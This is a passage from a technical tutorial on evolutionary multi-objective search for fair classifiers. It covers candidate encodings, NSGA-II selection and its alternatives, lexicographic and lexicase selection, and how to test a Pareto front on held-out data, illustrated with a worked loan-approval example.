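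The encoding's weakness is that it influences fairness only indirectly. Different settings often produce the same tree, and then crossover and mutation have no effect. The search is also limited to trees that the learning algorithm would build, and that algorithm picks each split to separate the two outcomes, without considering groups. If a fairer tree needs a split that scores worse by this criterion, it may be unreachable with any combination of the five settings.

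FairRF, by d'Alosio and colleagues, adds a setting that directly changes the protected attribute. It trains random forests, collections of decision trees that vote, and optimises one fairness measure, the approval gap. Each candidate has six values. Five are forest settings: the number of trees, the split criterion, the maximum depth, the minimum number of cases for a split and the number of features to consider at each split. The sixth is the share of protected-attribute values that the algorithm flips in the training data, from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. The algorithm leaves the scoring data unchanged.

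Flipping weakens the link between the attribute and the outcome. In the loan example, the share who would repay is 18 percentage points higher in group 1 than in group 2, and the groups are equally large. If the algorithm flips a share s of the values at random, the expected gap between the recorded groups is

18 × (1 − 2s) percentage points

Flipping 10% of the values reduces the gap to 14.4 points, and flipping half of them removes it. Flipping all of them reverses the gap, so that belonging to group 2 looks like a sign of a good borrower. The permitted shares run from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, so the search can never return a forest trained on the original data. This omission is odd because that forest could well belong on the front, and adding 0 to the permitted values would fix it.

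Flipping changes only what the forest learns from the protected attribute. If an applicant's postcode also indicates their group, that information remains. Flipping also has no effect unless the attribute is one of the classifier's inputs. La Cava and Moore point out that some application areas explicitly forbid using demographic data in prediction, so flipping can't be used there.

The six values have only 13,230 possible combinations. Crossover has a 60% probability and cuts both parents' lists at the same random point, then swaps the parts after it. Mutation has a 20% probability and replaces some of a child's values with new random ones. The population is 50 and the search lasts 25 generations, but d'Alosio and colleagues report an average of only six evaluations per generation, which suggests that a run evaluates about 200 forests. A run takes around ten minutes on a 32-processor machine.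 D'Alosio and colleagues also built versions for logistic regression, nearest neighbours, single trees and support vector machines by changing the list of settings.

### Weights on the training data

Many learning algorithms accept a weight for each training example. An error on an example with weight 2 counts twice as much as an error on one with weight 1, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Adjusting the weights therefore changes what a classifier learns without modifying the algorithm.

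Saini and colleagues start from a fixed formula by Kamiran and Calders:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Saini and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Seven were white and three Hispanic, and six were promoted.

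| | People | P(group) × P(label) | P(group and label) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, promoted | 5 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| White, not promoted | 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Hispanic, promoted | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Hispanic, not promoted | 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without weights, the promotion rate is 71% for the white firefighters and 33% for the Hispanic ones. With the weights, the five promoted white firefighters have a total weight of 4.2 out of 7 and the one promoted Hispanic firefighter has 1.8 out of 3, so both rates are 60%.

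The formula gives only one set of weights, and so only one compromise. It equalises the rates in the training data, which doesn't guarantee equal rates in the predictions, and the weights are the same whatever classifier or fairness measure the user chooses. Saini and colleagues instead evolve the four weights, each between 0 and 2, with one fairness measure per run. The formula's weights, (0.84, 1.4, 1.8, 0.6), are one possible candidate. With k binary protected attributes there are 2^(k+1) weights, however many people are in the data, so two attributes need eight weights and three need 16.

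Crossover happens with a probability of 80% and takes each weight from either parent at random. In mutation, each weight has a 10% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm moves any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. These steps are so big that a weight of 1 that mutates ends up at exactly 0 or 2 about a third of the time. A weight of 0 removes a whole combination from the training data. If that combination is "Hispanic, not promoted", the only Hispanic firefighters left in the data are those who were promoted.

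Scoring each candidate requires training ten random forests because Saini and colleagues use ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the training data into ten parts, train a forest on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been used once for scoring. A population of 20 over 50 generations gives 1,000 candidates and 10,000 forests. They then retrain all 1,000 candidates on the full training set, which brings the total to about 11,000 forests. A single validation set would avoid most of this training, but the scores would be noisier, especially for small groups.

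A weight for each combination treats everyone in that combination alike. La Cava (2023), in *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models*, tests a more flexible encoding with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every person in the training data. His system, FOMO, uses existing evolutionary algorithms from a software library and works with almost any classifier that accepts weights. In his experiments it optimises one fairness measure at a time. The drawback is that the list of weights grows with the training data, so a census income dataset with 1,010 people in the training half needs 1,010 weights.

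La Cava therefore also tests a version that evolves a small model, which calculates each person's weight from their protected attributes. On the census data, a logistic regression has eight parameters to evolve and a neural network has 91. Evolving fewer numbers did not significantly increase the hypervolume, but none of the datasets had many more than 2,000 people, so even evolving a separate weight for each person was manageable. Both versions require training the classifier once per candidate, and La Cava stopped every run after an hour.

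The small model ignores the label, so two white firefighters with the same protected attributes always get the same weight, even if only one of them was promoted. It therefore can't reproduce the weights in the table, which are 0.84 for one and 1.4 for the other. The class weight that Valdivia and colleagues evolve distinguishes between labels but not between groups. The encoding of Saini and colleagues distinguishes between both labels and groups with very few numbers. Only a separate weight for each person can also distinguish between, say, a borrower who barely repaid and one who repaid easily, but so much freedom makes it easier to overfit the training data.

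### Feature subsets and evolved programs

A search can also choose which input columns a classifier receives. Brookhouse and Freitas, in *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm*, evolve a string with one bit per column, where 1 keeps the column and 0 drops it. A random forest with default settings then trains on the remaining columns.

A dataset with n columns has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets of columns. The census income data has 14 columns and therefore 16,383 subsets, few enough to try them all, though this would take some time. A crime dataset with 128 columns has about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

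Crossover takes each bit from one parent or the other at random, and mutation flips bits. In the first population, Brookhouse and Freitas gradually raise the probability that a bit is 1 from 0.1 to 0.5 across the candidates, so the expected number of columns for the crime data ranges from about 13 to 64. If every bit had a 50% chance of being 1, nearly all candidates would keep between 50 and 78 columns, and the search would start with no small subsets.

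They score each candidate with three-fold cross-validation. A population of 100 and 50 iterations give about 5,000 candidates, which means training about 15,000 forests. On most datasets they repeat this for ten different training sets, bringing the total to about 150,000 forests for each protected attribute. For the census data, 5,000 candidates is almost a third of all possible subsets, so evolution saves little computation compared with trying them all.

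The method optimises four fairness measures, but it gives accuracy priority over them instead of using dominance, and it returns one feature subset rather than a front. The encoding would work equally well with NSGA-II. The encoding's main limitation is that it can only remove information. If income helps to predict repayment but also differs between the groups, the search can keep or drop income but can't reduce its influence.

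La Cava and Moore build new features instead. Each candidate is a set of up to 20 small programs, each calculating one feature from the original columns. For a loan, one program might divide debts by income and another might test whether income is above a threshold. A logistic regression turns these features into a prediction. In genetic programming, crossover typically swaps parts of two programs, and mutation replaces part of a program with new code. As in Zhang and colleagues' networks, gradient descent also adjusts the numerical weights for a fixed number of steps in each generation. The version that uses NSGA-II has one fairness objective.

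A run with a population of 100 over 100 generations produces about 10,000 candidates. Measured running times were about two to five times longer than the game-theoretic method's, a smaller difference than the estimated 50 times as much model training would suggest. The encoding can represent a huge variety of features, and a person can read the resulting programs if they stay short. However, the final classifier is always a logistic regression, and limits on the number and depth of the programs rule out more complicated features.

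### Choosing an encoding

The type of model usually narrows the choice most. A bank that has to use a particular kind of classifier, such as gradient-boosted trees, can't evolve network weights or programs, but it can evolve the way it trains that classifier. One weight per combination of group and label seems the best place to start. This list of weights is short, it acts on groups and labels directly, and the finished classifier doesn't need the protected attribute as an input. However, the classifier has to accept weights, and every combination has to contain enough people. Hyperparameters could go into the same list without requiring more trainings per candidate, although none of the seven studies tests this.

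With large datasets, the main problem is the time needed to train each model. The easiest way to save time is to use fewer cross-validation folds, because a large validation set already gives fairly stable scores. Scoring a random population before running a full search is also worthwhile, because it takes no longer than one generation and random candidates were hard to beat in La Cava and Moore's experiments.

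The costs in the table come from the settings of each study, and most users could reduce them.

| What evolves | Model type | Data size | Training per run | Fairness measures optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights (Zhang and colleagues) | Small neural networks | Small to large, since bursts use batches | 20,000 to 30,000 short bursts | Two or eight |
| Hyperparameters (Valdivia and colleagues) | Any classifier that trains quickly | Small to medium | 15,000 trees or regressions | One |
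| Hyperparameters and flipped attributes (d'Alosio and colleagues) | Any classifier with the protected attribute as an input | Medium to large, since few models are needed | About 200 forests | One |
| One weight per group and label (Saini and colleagues) | Any classifier that accepts weights | Any, if every combination has enough people | About 11,000 forests, or 1,000 with a single validation set | One per run |
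| One weight per person (La Cava) | Any classifier that accepts weights | Up to a few thousand people | As many models as fit into an hour | One per run |
| A model that calculates weights (La Cava) | Any classifier that accepts weights | Any, but tested only on small datasets | As many models as fit into an hour | One per run |
| Feature subsets (Brookhouse and Freitas) | Any classifier | Small to medium, with many columns | About 15,000 forests per training set | Four, ranked below accuracy |
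| Programs (La Cava and Moore) | Logistic regression on readable features | Small | About 10,000 short trainings | One |

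## Running the evolutionary search

In every generation, the search selects which candidates to keep and which to use as parents for new ones. Most fairness studies use NSGA-II for both selections, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. NSGA-II suits problems with two objectives. With more than two, its ranking of candidates starts to fail, and several newer algorithms replace parts of it.

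### One generation of NSGA-II

This example adds two models, E and F, to the loan models A to D. E has an error of 0.16 and an approval gap of 0.17, and F has an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.15. The population has room for only three models, and currently contains A, D and F.

NSGA-II scores these three on both objectives and ranks them. D dominates F, and neither dominates A or is dominated by it, so A and D share the top rank and F ranks below them. To pick a parent, the algorithm holds a binary tournament, in which it draws two models at random and takes the one with the better rank. If the ranks are equal, it takes the more isolated model, and if they are equally isolated, it picks one at random. Crossover and mutation then turn the parents into three children, here B, C and E.

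NSGA-II merges the parents and their children into one pool of six, so parents can survive into the next generation. It then counts how many models dominate each one. A, E, B and C have a count of zero and form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside and lowers the counts of the models they dominate. D drops from one to zero and forms the second front alone. Once D is set aside, F forms the third.

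| Model | Error | Approval gap | Models that dominate it | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | none | 1 | infinite |
| E | 0.16 | 0.17 | none | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.10 | none | 1 | 1.71 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.04 | none | 1 | infinite |
| D | 0.22 | 0.12 | B | 2 | not needed |
| F | 0.30 | 0.15 | B, C, D | 3 | not needed |

The next population takes whole fronts in order until one doesn't fit. Here the first front already has four models for three places, so the crowding distance has to decide. For each objective, it takes the distance between a model's two neighbours on the front and divides it by the front's full range. The sum over the objectives is the crowding distance. B lies between E and C, so its distance is

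(0.25 − 0.16) / (0.25 − 0.15) + (0.17 − 0.04) / (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71

E lies between A and B and has a crowding distance of 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93. The models at the two ends, A and C, get an infinite distance, which protects the most accurate model and the fairest one. NSGA-II therefore keeps A, B and C and drops E, although no model dominates it. With four places it would also keep E, and with five it would keep D as well.

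Letting parents compete with their children is called elitism. The original NSGA lacked it, and Deb and colleagues cite earlier results that elitism speeds up a search and helps preserve good solutions.

Implementations differ in how they make the cut. The original version calculates all the distances once and then removes as many models as necessary. If ten models sit close together on one stretch of the front, nearly all of them have small distances, so a single cut can remove most of them. A later version removes one model at a time and updates its neighbours' distances after each removal. This version is better where the software offers it, because the updates take almost no time compared with training classifiers.

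### How a useless classifier takes a good one's place

Because the ends of a front have infinite distance, NSGA-II can keep a classifier that has no fairness gap but is useless. The classifier that refuses everybody has an error of 0.49 and a gap of 0. If it enters the pool, it replaces C as an end of the first front, and C becomes an interior model. The ranges also grow, which changes the distances to 1.41 for C, 0.91 for B and 0.59 for E. With three places to fill, NSGA-II keeps A, C and the useless classifier, and drops B, which is arguably the best compromise of all.

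The crowding distance therefore helps to explain why the trivial solutions that La Cava and Moore warn about persist. No model can have a fairness gap below zero, so the useless classifier keeps its protected place in every generation. It also wins tournaments and passes on its settings. The simplest remedy is a constraint, such as a maximum error of 0.35 or a minimum approval rate in every group. Deb and colleagues modify the dominance rule for this purpose so that any model that meets the constraints dominates any model that violates them.

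### Why the ranking weakens with more objectives

With many objectives, few models dominate each other. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, cite experiments in which the non-dominated share of the population quickly rose to 100% and few new solutions dominated any existing ones. When all solutions are non-dominated, NSGA-II selects among them by crowding distance alone.

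Unfortunately, the crowding distance has a flaw of its own. With two objectives, sorting a front by error also sorts it by approval gap, in reverse, so a model has the same neighbours on both. With three or more, its neighbour on one objective may be far away on the others. Zheng and Doerr illustrate this with five solutions and four objectives:

| Solution | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
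|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| Q | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| R | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| S | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

NSGA-II would delete the last solution first, even though it is by far the most isolated, since the other four form two tight pairs. Its neighbours on every objective have the values 99 and 101, so its crowding distance is only 4 × 2/101 = 0.08, the lowest of the five.

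Zheng and Doerr also prove that, with three or more objectives, NSGA-II needs exponential time to find the complete front of a very simple test problem, even with a population several times larger than the front. With two objectives, it solves the same problem quickly. The proof relies on many solutions having identical values, so that only a limited number get a positive crowding distance and NSGA-II chooses randomly among the rest. *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends this argument to another simple test problem. Scores such as cross-entropy rarely tie, and a fairness study needs a good selection of models, not every point on the front. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about classifiers than the five-solution example, which doesn't depend on ties.

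### Other ways to choose the survivors

*A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) repairs the crowding distance, while most other fixes replace it.

NSGA-III still sorts models into fronts, but it also spreads a fixed set of reference directions evenly through objective space. It rescales the objectives, assigns each model to the nearest direction and gives places first to the directions with the fewest models. Suppose the loan example has three directions, one for pure accuracy, one for pure fairness and one halfway between them. A and E belong to the accuracy direction, B to the middle one and C to the fairness direction, so with three places the algorithm again keeps A, B and C. Zheng and Doerr report that the difficulties they proved for NSGA-II do not arise with NSGA-III.

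The number of directions grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective is divided into p steps, M objectives have C(p + M − 1, M − 1) directions, where C is the number of combinations. Three objectives with twelve steps have 91 directions, while nine objectives have 165 with only three steps. Real fronts can also be lopsided, which leaves many directions without any model nearby.

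Two_Arch2 keeps two collections of models. It chooses one for closeness to the Pareto front and fills the other with non-dominated models that differ from each other. When the second collection grows too large, the algorithm trims it by keeping the extreme models, then repeatedly adding the model least like those already chosen. Zhang and colleagues use this rule after the search to pick 50 varied networks for an ensemble.

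The search uses the survival selection of SRA, the stochastic ranking algorithm. SRA scores every model with several indicators. Some give more weight to closeness to the Pareto front, and others to spread. SRA then sorts the population by comparing neighbouring models in a list, choosing the indicator for each comparison at random. Models that do well on all indicators rise to the top, and no single indicator's bias controls the result. SRA doesn't need dominance to separate the models, which matters in a search with eight fairness measures and cross-entropy as objectives.

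SMS-EMOA selects models by hypervolume contribution, the hypervolume that would be lost if the model were removed. Each generation, it creates one child and removes the model with the smallest contribution from the last front. Among A, E, B and C, with a reference point of (1, 1), that model is again E. The drawback is computing time. Bader and Zitzler (2008), in *HypE*, considered problems with six or more objectives infeasible for the hypervolume-based algorithms of the time.

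Bader and Zitzler's own algorithm, HypE, estimates the contributions by scattering random points through objective space and checking which models dominate each point. The estimates can be rough because selection uses only the order of the models. HypE also divides the credit for each region equally among the models that dominate it, so three models get a third each. In a test with two objectives and 100 repetitions, Bader and Zitzler compared the children produced by different ways of choosing parents. Shared credit led to a higher hypervolume than the usual hypervolume ranking in 63% of cases, and a higher one than random choice in 72%.

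NSGA-II is still a sensible default for optimising accuracy and one fairness measure. With two or three fairness measures, NSGA-III or SMS-EMOA is safer, since exact hypervolumes are still quick to compute with so few objectives. SRA and HypE can handle more objectives, but dropping redundant fairness measures first is likely to help more than using a better selection rule.

### Giving accuracy priority

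The algorithms described so far treat all objectives as equally important. Brookhouse and Freitas instead use a lexicographic rule, which compares candidates on the most important objective and moves to the next only if they nearly tie. They rank accuracy first, so the more accurate of two candidates wins a tournament if their accuracies differ by more than a tolerance of 0.01. Otherwise, the two are compared on fairness.

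In the loan example, A and E differ in error by exactly 0.01, which counts as a tie, so E wins because its gap is smaller. A and B differ in error by 0.03, so A wins even though B's gap is half as large. The code should allow for rounding when it compares A and E, because 0.16 − 0.15 comes out slightly above 0.01 in standard floating-point arithmetic.

Their measure of accuracy is the geometric mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

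√(TPR × TNR)

A classifier that rejects everyone scores 0 on this measure and ranks below any reasonable model. Under Pareto dominance, the same measure wouldn't rule that classifier out, because it would still have the smallest fairness gap.

The fairness comparison covers four measures: the gaps in approval rates, false positive rates and false negative rates, and consistency, which measures whether similar people get the same prediction. Brookhouse and Freitas don't want to favour any of them, so the algorithm compares the candidates under all 24 possible orders of the measures. In each order, the first measure on which the candidates differ by more than 0.01 decides the winner, and the candidate that wins more orders wins the comparison. If the candidates win equally many orders, accuracy decides.

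The procedure is a majority vote among the measures on which the two candidates clearly differ, because if there are k such measures, each comes first among them in 24/k of the 24 orders. Once a difference exceeds the tolerance, its size does not matter, so a candidate with an advantage of 0.30 on one measure loses to a rival with advantages of 0.02 on two others.

Near-ties can also produce cycles. Suppose three models have errors of 0.150, 0.158 and 0.166 and fairness gaps of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The second beats the first on fairness, the third beats the second on fairness, and the first beats the third on accuracy. Random tournaments still work when there are cycles, but a cycle leaves no single best model to select. Brookhouse and Freitas avoid this problem when choosing the model to carry over unchanged to the next generation. They shortlist every candidate whose error is within 0.01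 of the lowest, then compare only the shortlist on fairness. In the example, the shortlist contains the first two models, and the second wins.

### Should priorities be fixed in advance?

Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, argues that the choice between Pareto dominance and an order of priority should depend on what users need. Many users want only one region of the front, so a search that covers all of it uses training time on models that nobody would deploy. An order of priority is also easier to justify than numerical weights. A bank, for example, can more easily explain why it puts accuracy before fairness than why it chose a weight of 0.67. Freitas suspects that dominance is popular in research partly because researchers don't have to use the models, so they can avoid deciding what matters most.

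Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Fair Feature Selection* (Brookhouse and Freitas, 2023) compared a lexicographic search with NSGA-II on 21 problems and found that the lexicographic search usually gave more accurate models, without a significant loss of fairness.

The main objection to a strict priority is that it hides the compromise between accuracy and fairness. An accuracy-first search with a tolerance of 0.01 rejects B in favour of A, and would do so even if B had no gap. The user never sees how much fairer a model could be with another two percentage points of error. The search also returns only one model, so anyone who wants to see another compromise has to run it again.

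The tolerance is also a kind of weight. Freitas concedes that, other things being equal, an objective becomes more important as its tolerance shrinks, but considers tolerances less troublesome than weights in practice because people can more easily say which differences are negligible. Negligible differences are easier to identify in large datasets, but on a validation set of 200 people, an error difference of 0.01 is two people, which can easily be chance.

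Freitas notes that some users may put fairness ahead of accuracy if the law requires it. He proposes combining fixed priorities with Pareto search. A simple way is to turn firm requirements into constraints, such as an error of at most 0.20, and run an ordinary multi-objective search among the models that meet them. This avoids wasting effort on unacceptable models and still gives the user a choice. Fixed priorities are more attractive when a system must select a model automatically, with nobody to inspect the front.

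### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection also compares candidates on one criterion at a time, but it draws a new random order for every parent, so no criterion has lasting priority. La Cava and Moore adapted it to fairness in a method called FLEX. To choose one parent, it works as follows:

1. Start with the whole population and pick a protected group at random, such as women.
2. Toss a coin to decide whether to score the candidates by their loss in this group or by the difference between this loss and their overall loss.
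3. Keep the candidates whose score is within a tolerance of the best, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat with another random group until one candidate remains. If the groups run out first, choose at random among the remaining candidates.

The tolerance adapts to the candidates because it is the median absolute deviation of their scores, which is the median distance from the median score. If five candidates have losses of 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30 for women, the median is 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.08. Selection keeps the candidates whose loss is within 0.08 of the best, so only the first two stay. It removes few candidates on a group for which all do about equally well, but many on a difficult group. Candidates that are unusually good for a difficult group therefore have a real chance of becoming parents, even if their average performance is poor.

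La Cava and Moore hoped that sequences of groups would also protect intersections, such as older women. But the algorithm as printed calculates losses only for whole groups, such as all women and then all older people, so it protects intersections only if they are used as the groups. For example, if all four combinations of race and sex are equally large, a classifier that makes all of its errors on black men and white women still passes every fairness filter.

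The coin toss is also a compromise. La Cava and Moore acknowledge that it is less clear how to push for both accuracy and fairness with FLEX than with separate objectives. In their experiments, FLEX did not differ significantly from ordinary lexicase selection overall, so there is little reason yet to prefer FLEX.

### Population size, generations and mutation

Published settings vary widely.

| Study | Fairness measures optimised | Population × generations | Candidates scored | Mutation |
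|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairRF (d'Alosio and Moussa) | One | 50 × 25 | About 200 | 20% of children |
| Saini and colleagues | One per run | 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 10% of weights, standard deviation 1 |
| Brookhouse and Freitas | Four | 101 × 50 | About 5,000 | 5% probability |
| Zhang and colleagues, three objectives | Two | 100 × 200 | About 20,000 | All weights, standard deviation 0.005 or 0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues, nine objectives | Eight | 300 × 100 | About 30,000 | All weights, standard deviation 0.1 |

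Studies should report how many candidates they scored, because multiplying the population size by the number of generations can give a misleading count. For FairRF, the product is 1,250, about six times the number actually scored, because the search selects only five forests for the next generation.

The population has to be large enough to cover the front. With two objectives, the front is a curve, and 20 models can cover it reasonably well. With three objectives, it is usually a surface, and the same spacing takes about 20² = 400 models. With nine objectives, a population of 300 has only about two models along each of the front's eight dimensions (300^(1/8) ≈ 2.04). No population small enough to train can cover such a front evenly, which is another reason to limit the number of objectives.

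With a fixed amount of computation, a larger population means fewer generations. Saini and colleagues evolve only four or eight weights for most datasets, so a population of 20 is defensible. Longer lists of weights need a more varied starting population. La Cava and Moore used 100 models and 100 generations to roughly match the number of iterations and final models of the method they compared against.

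Mutation strength needs tuning because weak mutation fills the population with near-copies, while excessive mutation makes the search random guessing. Zhang and colleagues chose the mutation strength for three objectives by a grid search on each dataset. A check that takes less computation is to mutate a few good models before the main search and rescore them. The mutation is too weak if almost none of the scores change, and too strong if nearly all the children are much worse than their parents.

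### Keeping an archive

NSGA-II can end with a worse population than it had earlier. In the example, it dropped E (0.16, 0.17) for lack of space. Suppose the next generation produces a model G with an error of 0.17 and a gap of 0.18. E would dominate G, but E is gone and none of A, B and C dominates G, so G joins the first front.

Saini and colleagues prevent such losses by storing every candidate they evaluate in an archive and building the final front from it. Short lists of weights or settings take up almost no storage, and even 30,000 networks with 6,529 weights each need only about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The archive should also include each candidate's scores, random seed and generation, so that it is possible to check later whether the search stalled.

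### Knowing when to stop

All the studies in the table stopped the search after a fixed number of generations. This keeps the amount of computation predictable, but doesn't show whether the search had converged. A convergence curve gives a better idea. Zhang and colleagues plot the hypervolume every ten generations, averaged over 30 trials. They calculate it on test data, which is fine for describing a finished search, but a decision about when to stop should use validation data.

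It helps to plot hypervolume for both the archive and the current population, using the same reference point. On the data used for scoring, the archive's curve can never fall. If the population's curve falls while the archive's stays level, the population is losing good models. A third curve, on validation data not used for scoring, reveals overfitting if it falls while the others rise.

A search has probably stopped too early if the archive's curve is still rising at the end, or if many models on the final front come from the last few generations. Another test is to train one classifier for accuracy alone, with the same encoding and a similar budget. If it is clearly more accurate than every model on the front, the search hasn't yet reached the high-accuracy end of the front.

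A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may have either converged or collapsed to one region. Many identical scores, a narrow range of approval gaps or a long empty stretch in the front suggest a collapse. Running times can also help identify it. La Cava and Moore noticed that their NSGA-II runs finished sooner than the other full evolutionary runs, and suspected that NSGA-II was biased towards smaller models.

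Zhang and colleagues also measure how well the final models cover the best front known from all their runs. With two fairness measures, the average coverage score was 0.85 on Dutch, a dataset about occupations, but only 0.002 on Student. Student is a small dataset, so differences between validation and test data may explain its low score as much as the search does. Restarting the search from a new random population with stronger mutation, and scoring the results on the same validation data, can separate the two explanations. If the new run finds models that dominate the old front or fill gaps in it, the first search had collapsed.

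## Extracting a front that holds on new data

The candidates that no other candidate dominates are easy to pick out when a search ends. The front they form usually looks better than it is, because the search selected models that did well on one sample of people. On new people the scores change, and some of the models are dominated.

### Three roles for data

The learning algorithm fits each classifier's parameters on the training data. The search scores candidates on the validation data, and those scores determine which ones survive and reach the front. The test data stays unused until the search is over, and is then used to measure how the finished models perform on people whose data did not influence them. Cross-validation uses the same people for training and validation in turn, but the test set still has to be separate.

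When accuracy is the only objective, a researcher can select the model with the lowest validation error and report its test error. A front is harder to test because it depends on comparisons between models, and their results can change on new data. Suppose a search returns the loan models A, E, B and C, and the bank then scores them on a test set.

| Model | Validation error | Validation gap | Test error | Test gap |
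|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

No model dominates another on the validation data, but A dominates E on the test data. A bank that wanted the lowest error with an approval gap of at most 0.18 would have chosen E and ended up with a gap of 0.21.

Models can also swap places on the front without any becoming dominated. The model that looked fairer may turn out to be the more accurate one, so a user who chose it for fairness gets a different compromise from the one they wanted.

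### The *Mind the Gap* protocol

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in scoring every candidate on the test set and keeping the ones that are non-dominated there. This procedure overestimates the result, because it drops models like E that a user could well have chosen. It also leaks test data into the selection, so a method can improve its score by returning as many models as possible.

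Their own protocol works like this:

1. Build the front from validation scores and fix the list of returned models, here A, E, B and C.
2. Score these models on the test set and compare them only with each other.
3. Form the optimistic front from the models that no other returned model dominates: A, B and C.
4. Form the pessimistic front from the models that dominate no other returned model: E, B and C.
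5. Compute the hypervolume of both fronts. The difference is the approximation gap.

In symbols, let R be the set of returned models and let m ≺ m′ mean that m dominates m′ on the test data:

optimistic front = {m in R : there is no m′ in R with m′ ≺ m}

pessimistic front = {m in R : there is no m′ in R with m ≺ m′}

With a reference point of (1, 1), the example has a hypervolume of 0.808 on the validation data. On the test data it is 0.765 for the optimistic front and 0.756 for the pessimistic one, so the approximation gap is 0.009.

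Method X beats method Y if X's pessimistic hypervolume is higher than Y's optimistic one. The result is stronger if X's pessimistic front also dominates Y's optimistic front. Feurer and colleagues tested this on the German credit data, using 600 people for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They used random search to tune a random forest and a linear classifier for precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the true positive rate), with no fairness measure.

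| Hypervolume | Forest, 200 settings tried | Forest, 500 settings | Linear, 200 settings | Linear, 500 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.643 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Optimistic | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| Pessimistic | 0.606 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.564 |
| Approximation gap | 0.021 | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

After 200 settings, the forest is better, because its pessimistic estimate (0.606) is above the linear classifier's optimistic one (0.599). Extending the search to 500 settings improved both validation scores, but the ranges then overlap, so the comparison no longer shows which classifier is better. The result at 200 settings is also limited, because the forest's front did not dominate all of the linear models.

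The verdict is also fragile because its margin is only 0.007. The test set has only about 60 positive cases, so one more correct prediction among them raises recall by about 0.017. The protocol measures how the returned models change relative to each other, but not how uncertain their test scores are. Feurer and colleagues left repeated runs, cross-validation and fairness objectives to future work.

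The approximation gap has other limitations. If every model's error rose by 0.05 on the test data, the gap could still be zero, because no model would have become dominated. The gap is also very sensitive to a single bad model. If the bank had returned a fifth model that scored (0.30, 0.25) on the test set, the other four would all dominate it. It would then be the entire pessimistic front, and the pessimistic hypervolume would drop from 0.756 to 0.525. This is more likely to happen with methods that return many models.

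Another approach is to imitate how people use a front. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) optimises prompts for language models, with accuracy and cost as objectives and no fairness measure. It reports optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes, as well as noisy R2, a score Branke proposed in 2025. For each of many possible preferences, noisy R2 picks the best model on the validation data. It then averages how well the chosen models satisfy those preferences on the test data.

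For example, three banks might want to minimise error + λ × gap, with λ at 0.2, 0.5 and 2. On the validation data they would choose A, B and C, with an average sum of 0.25. On the test data the same choices average 0.29. The test average seems more useful to a prospective user, because it includes how much worse the choices made on the validation data perform on new data. It depends on which preferences the study samples, and a weighted sum never selects E, so a Chebyshev score would be better here.

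### What theory guarantees

Súkeník and Lampert (2024), in *Generalization in multi-objective machine learning*, prove results about how a measured front relates to the true one. Their theory covers any number of objectives, and they argue that it applies to fairness measures. They assume that, with high probability, the measured value of each objective i is within some distance cᵢ of its true value for every model considered.

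The good news is that the measured front misses little. For every truly Pareto-optimal model h, it contains a model g with

true valueᵢ(g) ≤ true valueᵢ(h) + 2cᵢ

on all objectives at once. The reason is simple. Either h is on the measured front itself, or some model there has measured values at least as good. That model may be worse than it looks by cᵢ, and h may be better than it looks by cᵢ, which adds up to 2cᵢ.

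A measured front can contain models that are far from the true front. Suppose a search finds only two models, both with a true approval gap of 0.10, but with errors of 0.18 and 0.30. If noise makes the second model's gap look like 0.09, neither model dominates the other and both reach the measured front, even though the second is much less accurate and no fairer.

Súkeník and Lampert construct a more extreme case in which the outcomes are coin flips. The objectives are the classifier's error and its complexity, measured by how often its prediction switches as the input increases. Every classifier has a true error of 0.5, so only the simplest ones are truly optimal. But more complex classifiers fit the sample better, so many of them appear on the measured front.

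They can rule out such cases if the true front satisfies a condition called ray completeness. With two objectives, a continuous front that runs from one axis to the other satisfies it. Reaching both axes requires a classifier with zero error, so most fairness problems fail the condition. A front that fails it may still avoid such cases.

The guarantee can also be very loose. Take 1,000 candidates, fixed in advance and scored on 200 people. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for the number of candidates) gives, for the error rate at 95% confidence,

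c = √(ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 200)) = 0.16

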